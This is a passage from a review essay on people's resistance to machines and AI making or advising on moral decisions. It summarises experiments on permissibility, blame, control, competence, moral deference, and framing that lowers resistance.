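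Better evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment without a machine. Bigman and Gray gave 485 people different descriptions of Colonel Jones before his drone strike. They rated permissibility at 3.27 when the description gave him high agency and 2.71 when it gave him low agency. The ratings were 3.24 for high experience and 2.76 for low experience. Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, these differences show that people evidently care whether a decider can think and feel. But each difference was only about half a point, while the gap between the colonel and CompNet in the earlier drone study was 1.63. Accountability is one of several rival explanations for the rest of the gap, since even a colonel described as cold and thoughtless is a person who can face a court martial.

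### Advisers and experts

Bigman and Gray also looked for conditions under which people would accept a machine. In Study 7, they asked 100 people who should decide about Jason. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people therefore wanted the machine's advice but wanted a human to make the final decision, though if the doctor always followed the recommendation, the machine would in effect be deciding. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experimental studies from psychology, economics, medicine and other fields and suspected a similar general pattern, in which people dislike giving up a decision entirely but welcome automated advice and sometimes rely on it too much. They call this a hypothesis because few of the studies tested it directly.

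Study 9 was about expertise. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's remained 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. This suggests that most people will give up their preference for a human if they can see that more people die as a result. The remaining 28% preferred a doctor whose decisions turned out badly five times as often, which is algorithm aversion even on the strictest definition.

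The advantage disappeared when Bigman and Gray showed each participant only one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Participants also read, for comparison, that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The higher rate still made no detectable difference to permissibility ratings. The machine with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

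Bigman and Gray interpret the result as showing that people overlook a machine's competence unless a direct comparison makes it obvious, but a higher success rate did not significantly raise the doctor's permissibility ratings either. Perhaps the scale measures who is entitled to decide, and people do not think outperforming colleagues makes a doctor more entitled. Choosing between two deciders is a more practical matter, so a child's chances of recovery count for more. People cannot make such a comparison on a question like assisted dying, because no adviser can have a success rate on it.

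### Is morality the cause?

Bigman and Gray admit that they did not test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions, since none of their nine studies included a non-moral decision for comparison. The gaps they found are large, with most Cohen's d values between 0.62 and 1.61, while the average resistance that Zehnle and colleagues found across hundreds of results was 0.21. But the machines in Bigman and Gray's studies also had full control, the stakes were extreme, and people were judging what should be allowed instead of choosing for themselves. Any of these could strengthen resistance, whether or not the decision is a moral one.

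People can be averse to algorithms even when a decision has no moral content. Chugunova and Sele point out that moral content cannot explain why Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided an algorithm when forecasting airline passenger numbers. It is still unclear whether moral content makes the aversion stronger.

Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants could delegate a calculation task to another person or to an algorithm, and a third person received the earnings. Participants were more likely to choose the person, and even punished others who chose the algorithm, although the task was objective and computers are good at calculation. Gogoll and Uhl measured how much people trusted the algorithm and how useful they thought it was, and neither explained the pattern. They conclude that people may have an aversion "per se" to machines in the moral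 domain. Because they reached this conclusion by elimination, an explanation they didn't measure could still account for the result.

Two of the same researchers later got a different result in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). Participants worked on ten visual logic puzzles, then chose whether their own performance or an agent's would affect another player's pay. For some the agent was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. Participants saw a chart of how often the agent made mistakes. They were not significantly less willing to delegate to the algorithm than to the person, and their choices seemed to depend on what they expected to be best for the other player.

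The later experiment does not refute the earlier one, because its puzzles involved recognising patterns instead of calculating, participants saw how well the agent performed, and each was offered only one kind of agent. But its result is evidence against an aversion that appears whenever a machine's work affects someone else. When the agent failed, the affected players were also more lenient towards the person who had delegated if the agent was a machine, which is hard to reconcile with a general taboo.

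*Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five experiments on investment decisions, with 3,828 participants in total. Three of the experiments compared morally controversial companies with ordinary ones, whereas Bigman and Gray did not compare moral decisions with ordinary ones. In Study 2, people imagined that a fund manager or "a computer algorithm" could exclude companies from their pension fund, and rated this on the same permissibility scale. In Studies 4 and 5, people looked at charts of past share prices and chose whether a group of people with some investment knowledge or a simple neural network trained on those prices should predict the next ones.

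| Experiment | Measure | Controversial companies | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (1,231 people) | Permissibility gap in favour of the human | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Study 4 (705 people, with a bonus for picking the better forecaster) | Share choosing the algorithm | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| Study 5 (743 people, told that both perform about equally) | Share choosing the algorithm | 43.0% | 42.4% |

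Niszczota and Kaszás expected people to be more averse to machines when the companies were controversial. Study 4 showed this, Study 2 showed the reverse, and Study 5 showed no difference. When they pooled Studies 4 and 5, the type of company made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues cite this paper as suggesting that people especially prefer humans for financial decisions with moral implications, but only Study 4 supports that claim.

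Niszczota and Kaszás offer a sensible explanation for Study 2. An algorithm can easily follow a rule such as "no tobacco companies", but finding the badly behaved firms in a respectable industry takes judgment. If they are right, people objected to the algorithm more where the moral question was less clear-cut. The explanation also reveals a weakness in the comparison, because the ordinary companies also raised moral questions. Before giving their ratings, participants in both groups had judged how morally appropriate it would be for their pension fund to invest in the companies.

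The price forecasts have the opposite problem, because predicting the price of a tobacco share is no more a moral decision than predicting the price of a car maker's, even if owning the tobacco share is a moral matter. So these experiments can't rule out a special aversion in matters of life and death. They do show that people are not reliably more averse to algorithms when the subject of a decision is more moral, and that they can object to a machine choosing ordinary investments about as strongly as to one deciding on a child's surgery. The permissibility gap was 0.77 for ordinary companies and 0.72 when Jason recovered.

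### People with a stake in the decision

Bigman and Gray note that their participants all judged other people's dilemmas, and that the aversion might be weaker or stronger among people who are personally involved. Chugunova and Luhan tested people who were affected by the decision. In their experiment, two players earned money from three tasks and could choose whether a third person or an algorithm would divide the total between them. There was no correct division, since one person may think the money should be split according to effort and another that equal shares are fair.

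More than 60% of players chose the algorithm over a human. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to do this to avoid a biased human, so in some groups they let the human favour players with similar tastes in paintings. This made little difference, and most players preferred the algorithm even when the human had no way to be biased. Players considered the algorithm's decisions just as fair as human ones but were slightly less satisfied with them. They reacted worst to divisions that fitted no recognisable principle of fairness, which the very simple algorithm was more likely to produce. A current chatbot could give a principle for almost any division it proposed, so this source of dissatisfaction may well have weakened since 2022.

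In the most recent of these experiments, *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked more than 5,600 people to make a moral choice between two donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both can save lives, and an independent charity evaluator rates both charities among the best. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to "an AI" about which they learned nothing more. Hüholt and Szech paid out one in ten of the donations.

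Among 800 participants, mainly students, 17% delegated the decision when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was a person. In larger samples representative of Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. A general aversion to machines in moral matters would predict the opposite. These results don't directly contradict Bigman and Gray, because the human alternative was a random stranger rather than a doctor, and participants didn't have to imagine a particular child dying in surgery. Most people kept the decision for themselves, whether the delegate was an AI or a person.

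However, the minority who delegated to the AI deferred to it without being persuaded, since they saw no reasons and knew that they would never learn which charity it had picked. When Hüholt and Szech asked the first group why they had delegated, 44% of those who chose the AI said that it would make a better decision, while only 4% of those who chose a person gave that reason. Participants had no information about the AI's abilities, and the choice had no agreed right answer, so their confidence was in AI in general. Of the people who found the decision very difficult, 41% delegated it to the AI or a person, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

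The experiment gives another reason for caution about mind perception, because it is further evidence that people's judgments about a machine's mind can follow from what they want to do with it. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its capacity for feeling slightly higher when the donation was real (1.83 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (1.70), although they had read the same description. Hüholt and Szech think that people adjusted their opinion of the AI to justify handing over an uncomfortable choice.

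Bigman and Gray wondered whether their results would hold outside North America, and suggested that people in Japan might be more accepting because they are more familiar with robots. Hüholt and Szech found no detectable difference between Germans and Americans in how much more they delegated to the AI than to a person. This is some evidence that the two Western countries are similar, but it does not test the suggestion about Japan.

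Whether the choice was real mattered more than the country. The share of participants who delegated was higher for the AI than for the person, by 5 percentage points when the donation was hypothetical and by 14 points when real money was at stake. If the same pattern holds for other moral choices, studies that use only hypothetical judgments, such as Bigman and Gray's, will overstate how reluctant people are to let a machine make a real choice.

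## Why people resist: competing explanations

One person might object to a machine deciding about Jason's operation because it would treat him as a survival statistic, and another because nobody could be held to account if he died. Both would give the machine a low permissibility rating, but a machine that took more account of Jason himself might satisfy only the first. Whether resistance will last as AI improves therefore depends on the reasons behind it. A perceived lack of mind, the explanation Bigman and Gray favour, does not account for all of their results. Other researchers point to how people expect machines to decide, who takes the blame, who keeps control and how well machines perform. Moral philosophers have also described a reluctance to defer that would apply to human advisers too.

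### Weighing outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right or wrong depends only on its consequences. In its best-known version, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Most people also care about rules, such as not killing, and about what they owe to particular people. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* that people expect algorithms to decide like consequentialists, by picking whichever option scores best on some measure (maximisation), and that people object to this in moral matters.

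The main examples were decisions by a health insurance company. In one study, 707 people rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to decide by data and measurable outcomes alone. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions, which ranged from sending out advertisements to covering a prescribed medicine. Another 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to replace an employee with an algorithm and rated how likely they were to switch to a competitor. They were least likely to switch if the algorithm would choose who received advertisements (1.81 out of 5) and most likely if it would decide which medicines to cover (3.38). They also had the strongest moral feelings about the decision on medicines.

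This is better evidence that moral content strengthens resistance than Bigman and Gray's, because they didn't compare moral decisions with non-moral ones. In a later study of 405 people, Dietvorst and Bartels found that moral feelings predicted a preference for a human even after controlling for how important people thought each decision was. Niszczota and Kaszás did not find a consistent effect of morality, perhaps because they mostly varied which companies a decision was about, while Dietvorst and Bartels varied the decision itself.

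To test whether maximisation was the reason, Dietvorst and Bartels told some participants that the insurer would train its new decision-maker, either an employee or an algorithm, to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes" when deciding which medicines to cover. These are the average likelihoods of switching, out of 5, among the 1,500 people who passed a comprehension check:

| New decision-maker | Maximising not mentioned | Trained to maximise |
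|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made the employee much less acceptable but changed the algorithm's acceptability little, which is consistent with people already assuming that the algorithm would maximise. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so this assumption could account for about half of the resistance, unless people thought that even a trained employee would sometimes make an exception to the policy for a desperate patient.

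The choice of an insurance company complicates the result. Participants did not learn which outcomes the company would maximise, and many may have assumed it would cut costs. They could have objected to an insurer putting profit before patients without objecting to decisions based on consequences.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of advisers who had nothing to gain. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find a group of people in hiding. A human or an AI adviser then recommended either sacrificing one person for the greater good or refusing to, because killing is wrong. Participants trusted the AI less than the human, although both gave the same recommendations with the same one-sentence justifications. They also trusted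 advisers who recommended a sacrifice less than those who refused, once the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Across the four studies, people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones.

Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human one even when both had just refused to sacrifice anyone, and the trust gap did not depend significantly on which advice the AI gave (p = 0.059, so some dependence is possible). This is evidence against the idea that people distrust AI advisers because they expect them to be utilitarian. That explanation could still hold if participants took the AI's refusal for a fluke. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser, perhaps because they thought it would recommend a sacrifice next time.

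If this explanation is right, resistance should weaken as people get used to chatbots that talk fluently about rights, promises and duties. It might weaken even if the chatbots don't seem more humanlike. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people facing high-stakes dilemmas attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot than to a warm one, especially when it gave utilitarian advice.

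### Someone to blame

People may resist machines because they want someone to answer for the decision. Nobody can shame or fine a computer, but when a judge sends the wrong person to prison, the public can demand an explanation and perhaps the judge's removal.

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reports that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when a driver and a partly automated car both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people blame the driver more. Researchers do not yet know why, or whether people also blame the human more when responsibility is shared outside driving. If they do, people who act on a chatbot's bad advice would probably get most of the blame.

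*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read advice recommending one of the options, written by another person or by GPT-4, a 2023 language model. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned each decision-maker's choice, any advice they had received, and its source. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

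| What the advice recommended | Points spent punishing a selfish choice after human advice | After AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Giving some away | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing selfish decision-makers who had received no advice, and they spent less on punishing those who had received selfish advice. They considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI instead of a person, but did not punish them more. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a one-point difference in punishment.

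By contrast, participants in Myers and Everett's dilemmas said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. Unlike the evaluators, who gave up money to punish, they could assign blame for free. The dilemmas were also about killing, so people may care about the source of advice only when the stakes are high.

Fear of blame could also push people towards machines or away from them. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms. But in the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues, players who lost out were more lenient towards someone who had delegated to a machine, which gives a person worried about blame a reason to use one. The explanation also applies less to advice than to machines that decide alone, because the office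 worker who reports a colleague on a chatbot's advice can still be held responsible.

A more capable AI would be no easier to punish, so resistance based on accountability should persist unless the law makes it clear who is liable. A more humanlike AI might seem more blameworthy, however. In Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, 625 British participants judged the actions of "Alice", described either as a human or as a machine with more or less capacity to plan and to feel. The researchers estimated how much the perceived wrongness of an act rose as its perceived harm went from the bottom of the scale to the top. With perceived intention at its median of 0.2, and all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the increase was:

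human: 0.204 + 0.226 × 0.2 = 0.25
machine with high agency: 0.215 + 0.310 × 0.2 = 0.28
machine with low agency: 0.38

So people judged the low-agency machine more by the damage it did, and judged the high-agency machine almost as they would a person. Describing the machine as able to feel made no reliable difference. Participants judged what Alice had already done, not whether Alice should have been allowed to decide. Still, the result suggests that people may come to think an AI that appears to plan can be at fault, even if nobody can punish it.

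### Keeping the final say

People may resist machine judgment because they want to make their own decisions. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) had 211 people in the UK imagine investing part of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. With each option, either the participant made the final decision or the money was invested automatically. The promised return was either 3% or 21%. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

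Returns mattered far more than control. The average preference was 4.97 when the algorithm offered the higher return and 2.57 when it did not. It was 3.99 when participants had the final say and 3.49 when they did not. In a second experiment, in which 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, control made no significant difference.

Results differed in a third group of 210 people, who imagined a dating service that would choose a match for them. Having the final say over the algorithm's choice raised the average preference for it from 2.66 to 4.36. Increasing its accuracy from 75% to 95% raised the preference less, from 2.89 to 4.19. People evidently care more about control when a choice is personal and success is harder to define than profit.

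But they wanted the same control over the human matchmaker. Having the final say shifted preferences towards the human by 1.69 points and towards the algorithm by 1.70. A desire for control therefore makes people reluctant to hand a decision to anyone, and it makes them prefer humans only if they assume that a machine will give them less say. It also cannot explain why participants still leaned slightly towards the human matchmaker (an average of about 3.1) when both options offered equal control.

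Schaap and colleagues did not test moral decisions, but a desire for control would help explain why most of Hüholt and Szech's participants chose between the two charities themselves, whether the alternative was to let an AI or a person choose. As machines improve, more people should be willing to give up control where results are easy to measure, as with investments. A chatbot that only gives advice leaves the decision to the user, so people who resist machines to keep control have little reason to resist a chatbot's opinion on assisted dying.

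### Doubts about competence

The simplest explanation is that people think a machine would do the job badly. If so, evidence that it does the job well should remove their resistance. In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, it did so for most people who saw that the machine had a higher success rate than the doctor.

People may still resist machines that perform as well as humans. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative German survey in which people thought human experts would be wrong 20–30% of the time when predicting loan defaults or reoffending, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Contested value questions have no error rate to compare with that standard, so doubts about a machine's moral competence might last indefinitely.

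However, people seem willing to infer moral competence from general intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 739 people read about either an AI or a man. Some read that a scientific breakthrough raised its or his intelligence from very low to superhuman. They rated the AI or the man as more moral after the change, although they had read only about intelligence. This effect was stronger for the AI, and trust increased only for the AI. But people did not think the more intelligent AI was any less dangerous.

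Participants might have taken "intelligence" to include wisdom or good sense, so in three further studies Myers and Everett defined it as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still expected a more intelligent AI to understand morality better and to be more motivated to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent system to have better understanding, but not better motives. AI safety researchers call this the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. For example, making a chess computer better at chess would not give it the goal of feeding the hungry. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that anyone who reasons well enough will recognise moral reasons and be moved by them. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable models currently tend to match human moral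 views better, but attribute this mainly to developers' deliberate safety training.

If doubts about competence are a major cause of resistance, people may become more willing to take moral advice from AI as it improves at programming or medicine, even though skill at either is weak evidence about its values. The evidence for this is indirect. Participants rated fictional systems, and the change from very low to superhuman intelligence is larger than any chatbot user is likely to notice. But in Myers and Everett's earlier experiment, participants who suspected that an AI's good advice was a fluke were judging an adviser with no record of achievement. People who have relied on a chatbot for years may be less suspicious.

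### The puzzle of moral testimony

People may be reluctant to defer even to another human on moral questions, though the explanations so far mostly assume they would happily follow one who was good enough. If a friend said she had no idea why she opposed assisted dying, except that her very reliable neighbour opposed it, her answer would seem strange. Nobody would find it strange if she relied on the same neighbour about whether a mushroom was poisonous.

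The philosopher Sarah McGrath described the problem in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Deference is "pure" when it relies on the adviser's moral judgment itself, rather than on their greater knowledge of relevant facts, such as how assisted dying laws have worked elsewhere. If there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, relying on those people should be as sensible as relying on a mushroom expert, but it seems worse. People who think that moral judgments only express attitudes can easily explain this, because on their view there is nothing for an expert to know. People who believe in moral truths need another explanation, and part of it may be that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no such independent check on moral opinions.

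Alison Hills offered a different answer in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from someone else's word, but argues that they do not gain moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in their own words and work out what to think about similar cases. If the office worker knows only that the chatbot said to report the padded expenses, the worker cannot justify the decision to the colleague and will not know what to do next month about a dinner that was half business and half pleasure. Hills argues that people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons, so they have good reason not to defer even to a reliable adviser.

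Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that taking moral advice is ordinary and often admirable. A worker who suspects that an old grudge is biasing their view of the colleague does well to ask a fair-minded friend. Sliwa thinks that when deferring to someone on a moral question seems strange, it does so for other reasons. Sometimes the question is controversial and it is unclear whom to trust, and deferring on a controversial factual question can seem just as odd. Other times the question is so easy that needing to ask reveals a problem with the person asking.

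David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) defends deference as a way to reduce the risk of wronging others. Someone may have repeatedly supported wars and later concluded that they were unjust, while a friend recognized this from the start. When the next war is proposed, relying on their own judgment instead of the friend's makes them more likely to support another unjust one. Enoch accepts that deferring may involve a loss, but thinks it self-indulgent to endanger other people for the sake of one's own moral understanding.

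Hills and Enoch can both be right, since losing some understanding may be acceptable when lives are at stake. But Enoch's argument only works if there is reason to think the adviser is more reliable, and people usually disagree about that on contested value questions. In the war example, the evidence for the friend's reliability is that the person repeatedly came to share the friend's view. Someone could notice the same pattern with a chatbot, but if the chatbot had helped change their mind, the pattern would be evidence of its influence as much as of its reliability.

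If people are reluctant to take moral views from anyone, they should discount human and machine advice equally. A 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, summarised by Myers and Everett, partly fits this. Participants read an answer from ChatGPT, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human adviser, and then considered whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. The answer influenced their judgments equally under both labels. Leib and colleagues also cite studies in which people followed ethical advice from AI and from humans to a similar extent. People report trusting AI advisers less, but this did not show up in how they used the advice.

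However, the answers changed people's judgments, so their equal influence does not show that participants equally refused moral testimony. Participants could still have been refusing it if the reasons in the answers, rather than the verdicts, persuaded them. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving people verdicts without reasons, on both moral and factual questions, from both humans and machines.

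On Hills's account, greater reliability should make no difference, because even a very reliable machine's verdict conveys no understanding. A chatbot that explains its reasoning and answers follow-up questions might help a user understand the issue, but that user would then no longer be deferring.

### Checking rules and weighing values

An experiment on two roles for AI helps separate these explanations. Deciding whether the law should permit assisted dying means weighing values, while checking that a hospital followed an existing law's procedure mostly means comparing records with rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of work moral compliance and conclude that people prefer an AI to a human for it.

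In four of the five studies, either an AI or a human executive checked whether a company was meeting ethical standards. People were more willing to buy from the company when the AI did the checking. For athletic shoes, average willingness to buy was 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the human. But participants had also read that lax standards could be profitable, and in most of the studies they read that executives' pay depended on profits. They may have been avoiding a human with an obvious conflict of interest.

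In the fifth study, which no longer involved an executive, 302 Americans rated whether an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (Everett) to 100 (the AI). When the job was to enforce existing rules on the treatment of workers, the average was 46.9, statistically indistinguishable from no preference. When the job was to set those rules, the average was 34.5, a clear preference for the human. The study therefore shows that people resist an AI less when it enforces rules than when it sets them, but it doesn't show that they prefer an AI enforcer to a human one.

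Loss of control cannot explain that 12-point difference, because participants had no control over the company in either case. A general reluctance to accept moral verdicts cannot explain it either, because it would count against Everett as much as against the AI. Accountability explains little more, because an AI is no easier to punish when it enforces rules, although it may be clearer who is responsible when a company has already committed itself to a standard.

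The idea that machines only weigh outcomes partly fits. Fixed rules leave an AI less room to trade workers' welfare against profit, but people who thought machines ignore rules would be unlikely to trust one to enforce them. Doubts about competence fit best, provided they vary by task. People may think an AI is good at checking suppliers' records but bad at judging what workers deserve. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked for reasons, 52% of those considering the rule-making job said moral questions need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% of those considering enforcement.

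Participants also said that an AI has no ulterior motives, a reason that none of the five explanations includes. It came up in 35% of answers about enforcement and 18% of answers about making the rules. A machine's lack of human feeling, which counts against it as a judge, may make it more acceptable as an inspector because it would gain nothing from a bribe.

This trust in a machine's impartiality seems easy to lose. In their fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues told some of the 601 participants that the AI or human inspector had previously put profit ahead of ethics. They expected this to eliminate the AI's advantage, but willingness to buy fell by about the same amount for both inspectors, from an average of 4.85 to 3.49 for the AI. People readily believed that an AI served its owner's interests once they had evidence of it. Users who learned that a company had slanted its chatbot's answers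 on assisted dying might react similarly.

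## Making a task seem objective, and other ways to lower resistance

Participants in the clothing-company study by Nyilasy and colleagues were less reluctant to let an AI enforce rules on the treatment of workers than to let it set them. If resistance depends on what people think a job involves, describing the job differently might be enough to reduce it. Objectivity framing does this by presenting a task as one that depends on measurable facts and benefits from quantitative analysis.

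Castelo and colleagues tried to make film and partner recommendations seem more objective, since people had rated these tasks among the least objective. Participants read a description that stressed how much quantitative analysis can help with the task, compared with intuition. They then saw the task as more objective, expected an algorithm to do it better, and considered the algorithm's recommendations more reliable.

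People tend to believe that machines are good at logic and bad at feeling. The framing leaves that belief alone and changes how they see the task, so that logic seems useful for choosing a partner. In Antoniou's model, this would make people believe the algorithm is more capable of the task, but it wouldn't reduce resistance from someone who simply dislikes dealing with a machine.

A more obvious remedy is to show people that the algorithm outperforms humans, but Castelo and colleagues report that such evidence is less convincing when a task seems subjective. That makes sense, because someone who thinks compatibility can't be measured won't be persuaded by evidence that an algorithm measures it well.

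### Two descriptions of one task

Castelo and colleagues ran a second advertising experiment on Facebook, with two ads for the same algorithmic dating advice. One ad only mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that "studies show that using objective, quantifiable data is the best way" to choose whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second ad, according to a Boston University summary that gives no click rates.

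This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one between Facebook ads, since the platform may well have shown the ad that promoted data to people who like data. The second ad also claimed support from "studies", which might have attracted clicks even from people who still saw dating as subjective.

A third experiment provides better evidence, because Castelo and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only the descriptions. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Castelo and colleagues also made algorithms seem more humanlike to some participants by telling them that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

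| How algorithms seemed | Reliance when the task was described as objective | Reliance when the task was described as subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Less humanlike | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| More humanlike | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The summary by Castelo and colleagues does not define the reliance score, but the values would be plausible as weights on advice. People relied almost twice as much on algorithms that seemed less humanlike if the task sounded objective, but the description of the task hardly mattered when the algorithms seemed more humanlike. Both descriptions were partly true, since company profits and investors' moods can both move prices. A firm could therefore change how much people rely on its algorithm without telling them anything false.

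Another way to lower resistance is to make the algorithm seem humanlike, which can persuade people that a machine can do intuitive work. Bigman and Gray's expressive computer voice did not persuade people in the case of surgery, perhaps because hearing a machine express feelings is less convincing than examples of what machines have done. Participants in 2019 had to be told that algorithms could write music or recognise emotions, but anyone who uses a chatbot in 2026 has probably seen it write a poem or respond to a bad mood. If chatbot users respond as those participants did, calling a task subjective should no longer put them off algorithms much. However, the 2025 Swiss survey still found a strong link between how objective people thought a task was and how much AI involvement they wanted, so familiarity with chatbots has not removed the pattern from stated preferences.

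### Reading the advice first

Another approach is to let people read what the machine writes, without changing how the task is described. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 moral dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style, then had it answer the same questions. All the dilemmas were published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so it is unlikely to have learned his answers in training.

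In a pilot study in autumn 2023, participants who did not know the sources rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful. When other participants had to choose between them, members of the public chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. Ethics experts (academics and clergy) chose it 55.5% of the time and business students 51.3%, but neither figure differed reliably from an even split.

The main experiment took place in 2025, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026). The 642 participants were randomly divided into three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas.

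| What participants saw | What they were asked | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with sources | Which advice was more useful to the person who had asked | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without sources | Which advice was more useful to the person who had asked | 53.7% |

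Meincke and colleagues conclude that resistance falls once people see how good the AI's advice is. The increase from 27.4% to 46.8% is large, but as they acknowledge, the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would want advice from, while the second compared two finished texts. People might well prefer to consult a human and still find the machine's answer more useful. That would fit the meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association, in which people favoured human advice mainly when they had to act on it. So the experiment can't show how much of the 19-point increase came from reading the advice.

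The experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind about AI, because the three groups contained different people and nobody answered both before and after reading. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) nevertheless describes participants as resistant at first and then more accepting.

The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the comparison between them is clean. Showing the sources reduced the share choosing AI by 7 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues take this as algorithm aversion that persists even when people can see the advice, but respect for Appiah could also explain it. Their published coefficients imply these average ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale:

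| Advice from | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.05 | 4.90 |
| Appiah | 4.94 | 5.18 |

Naming the sources lowered the AI's rating by 0.15 points, a change that could be due to chance, and raised Appiah's by 0.24. Much of the shift may therefore have come from Appiah being a well-known expert, an advantage that an ordinary person giving the same advice would not have. But an AI label can lower ratings even when the comparison is with an ordinary person. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read identical ChatGPT advice labelled as coming either from ChatGPT or from another online worker. They rated it less effective and less authentic under the ChatGPT label, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

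Meincke and colleagues measured "quality" by how useful readers found the advice, but on a moral question readers have no record of success to check that impression against. Penn Today reports that Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. If he is right, readers may have liked advice that matched widely shared views. That could be a virtue in advice about ordinary manners, but people have no widely shared view on a contested question like assisted dying.

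For four of the dilemmas, the AI did worse among people who had read its advice than among people who had not. These were less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear or pay admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah had given clear instructions, while the AI's advice was more abstract. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that some people want an adviser to commit to an answer. Chatbots that do so more readily than GPT-4 did might meet less resistance.

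Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could present AI and human recommendations together and let people consider the arguments before learning who wrote them. They admit that this raises questions about manipulation. One advantage for value questions is that people would have to judge the reasons without knowing whose they were. But people may also want to know whether the company behind a persuasive text has an interest in the answer, and they would learn that only after forming an opinion.

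### The rewritten question

Making a task seem objective does not give it an objective answer. A matchmaking service could test the dating ad's claim by matching half its clients by data and half by a matchmaker's intuition, then asking the couples a year later whether they were still together and happy. People might dispute that measure of a good match, but the results could at least show that the ad had promised too much. But no later event would show that liberty matters more than equality. Making a ranking of such values sound like data analysis might still increase people's reliance on a machine, although Castelo and colleagues did not test this on a value question.

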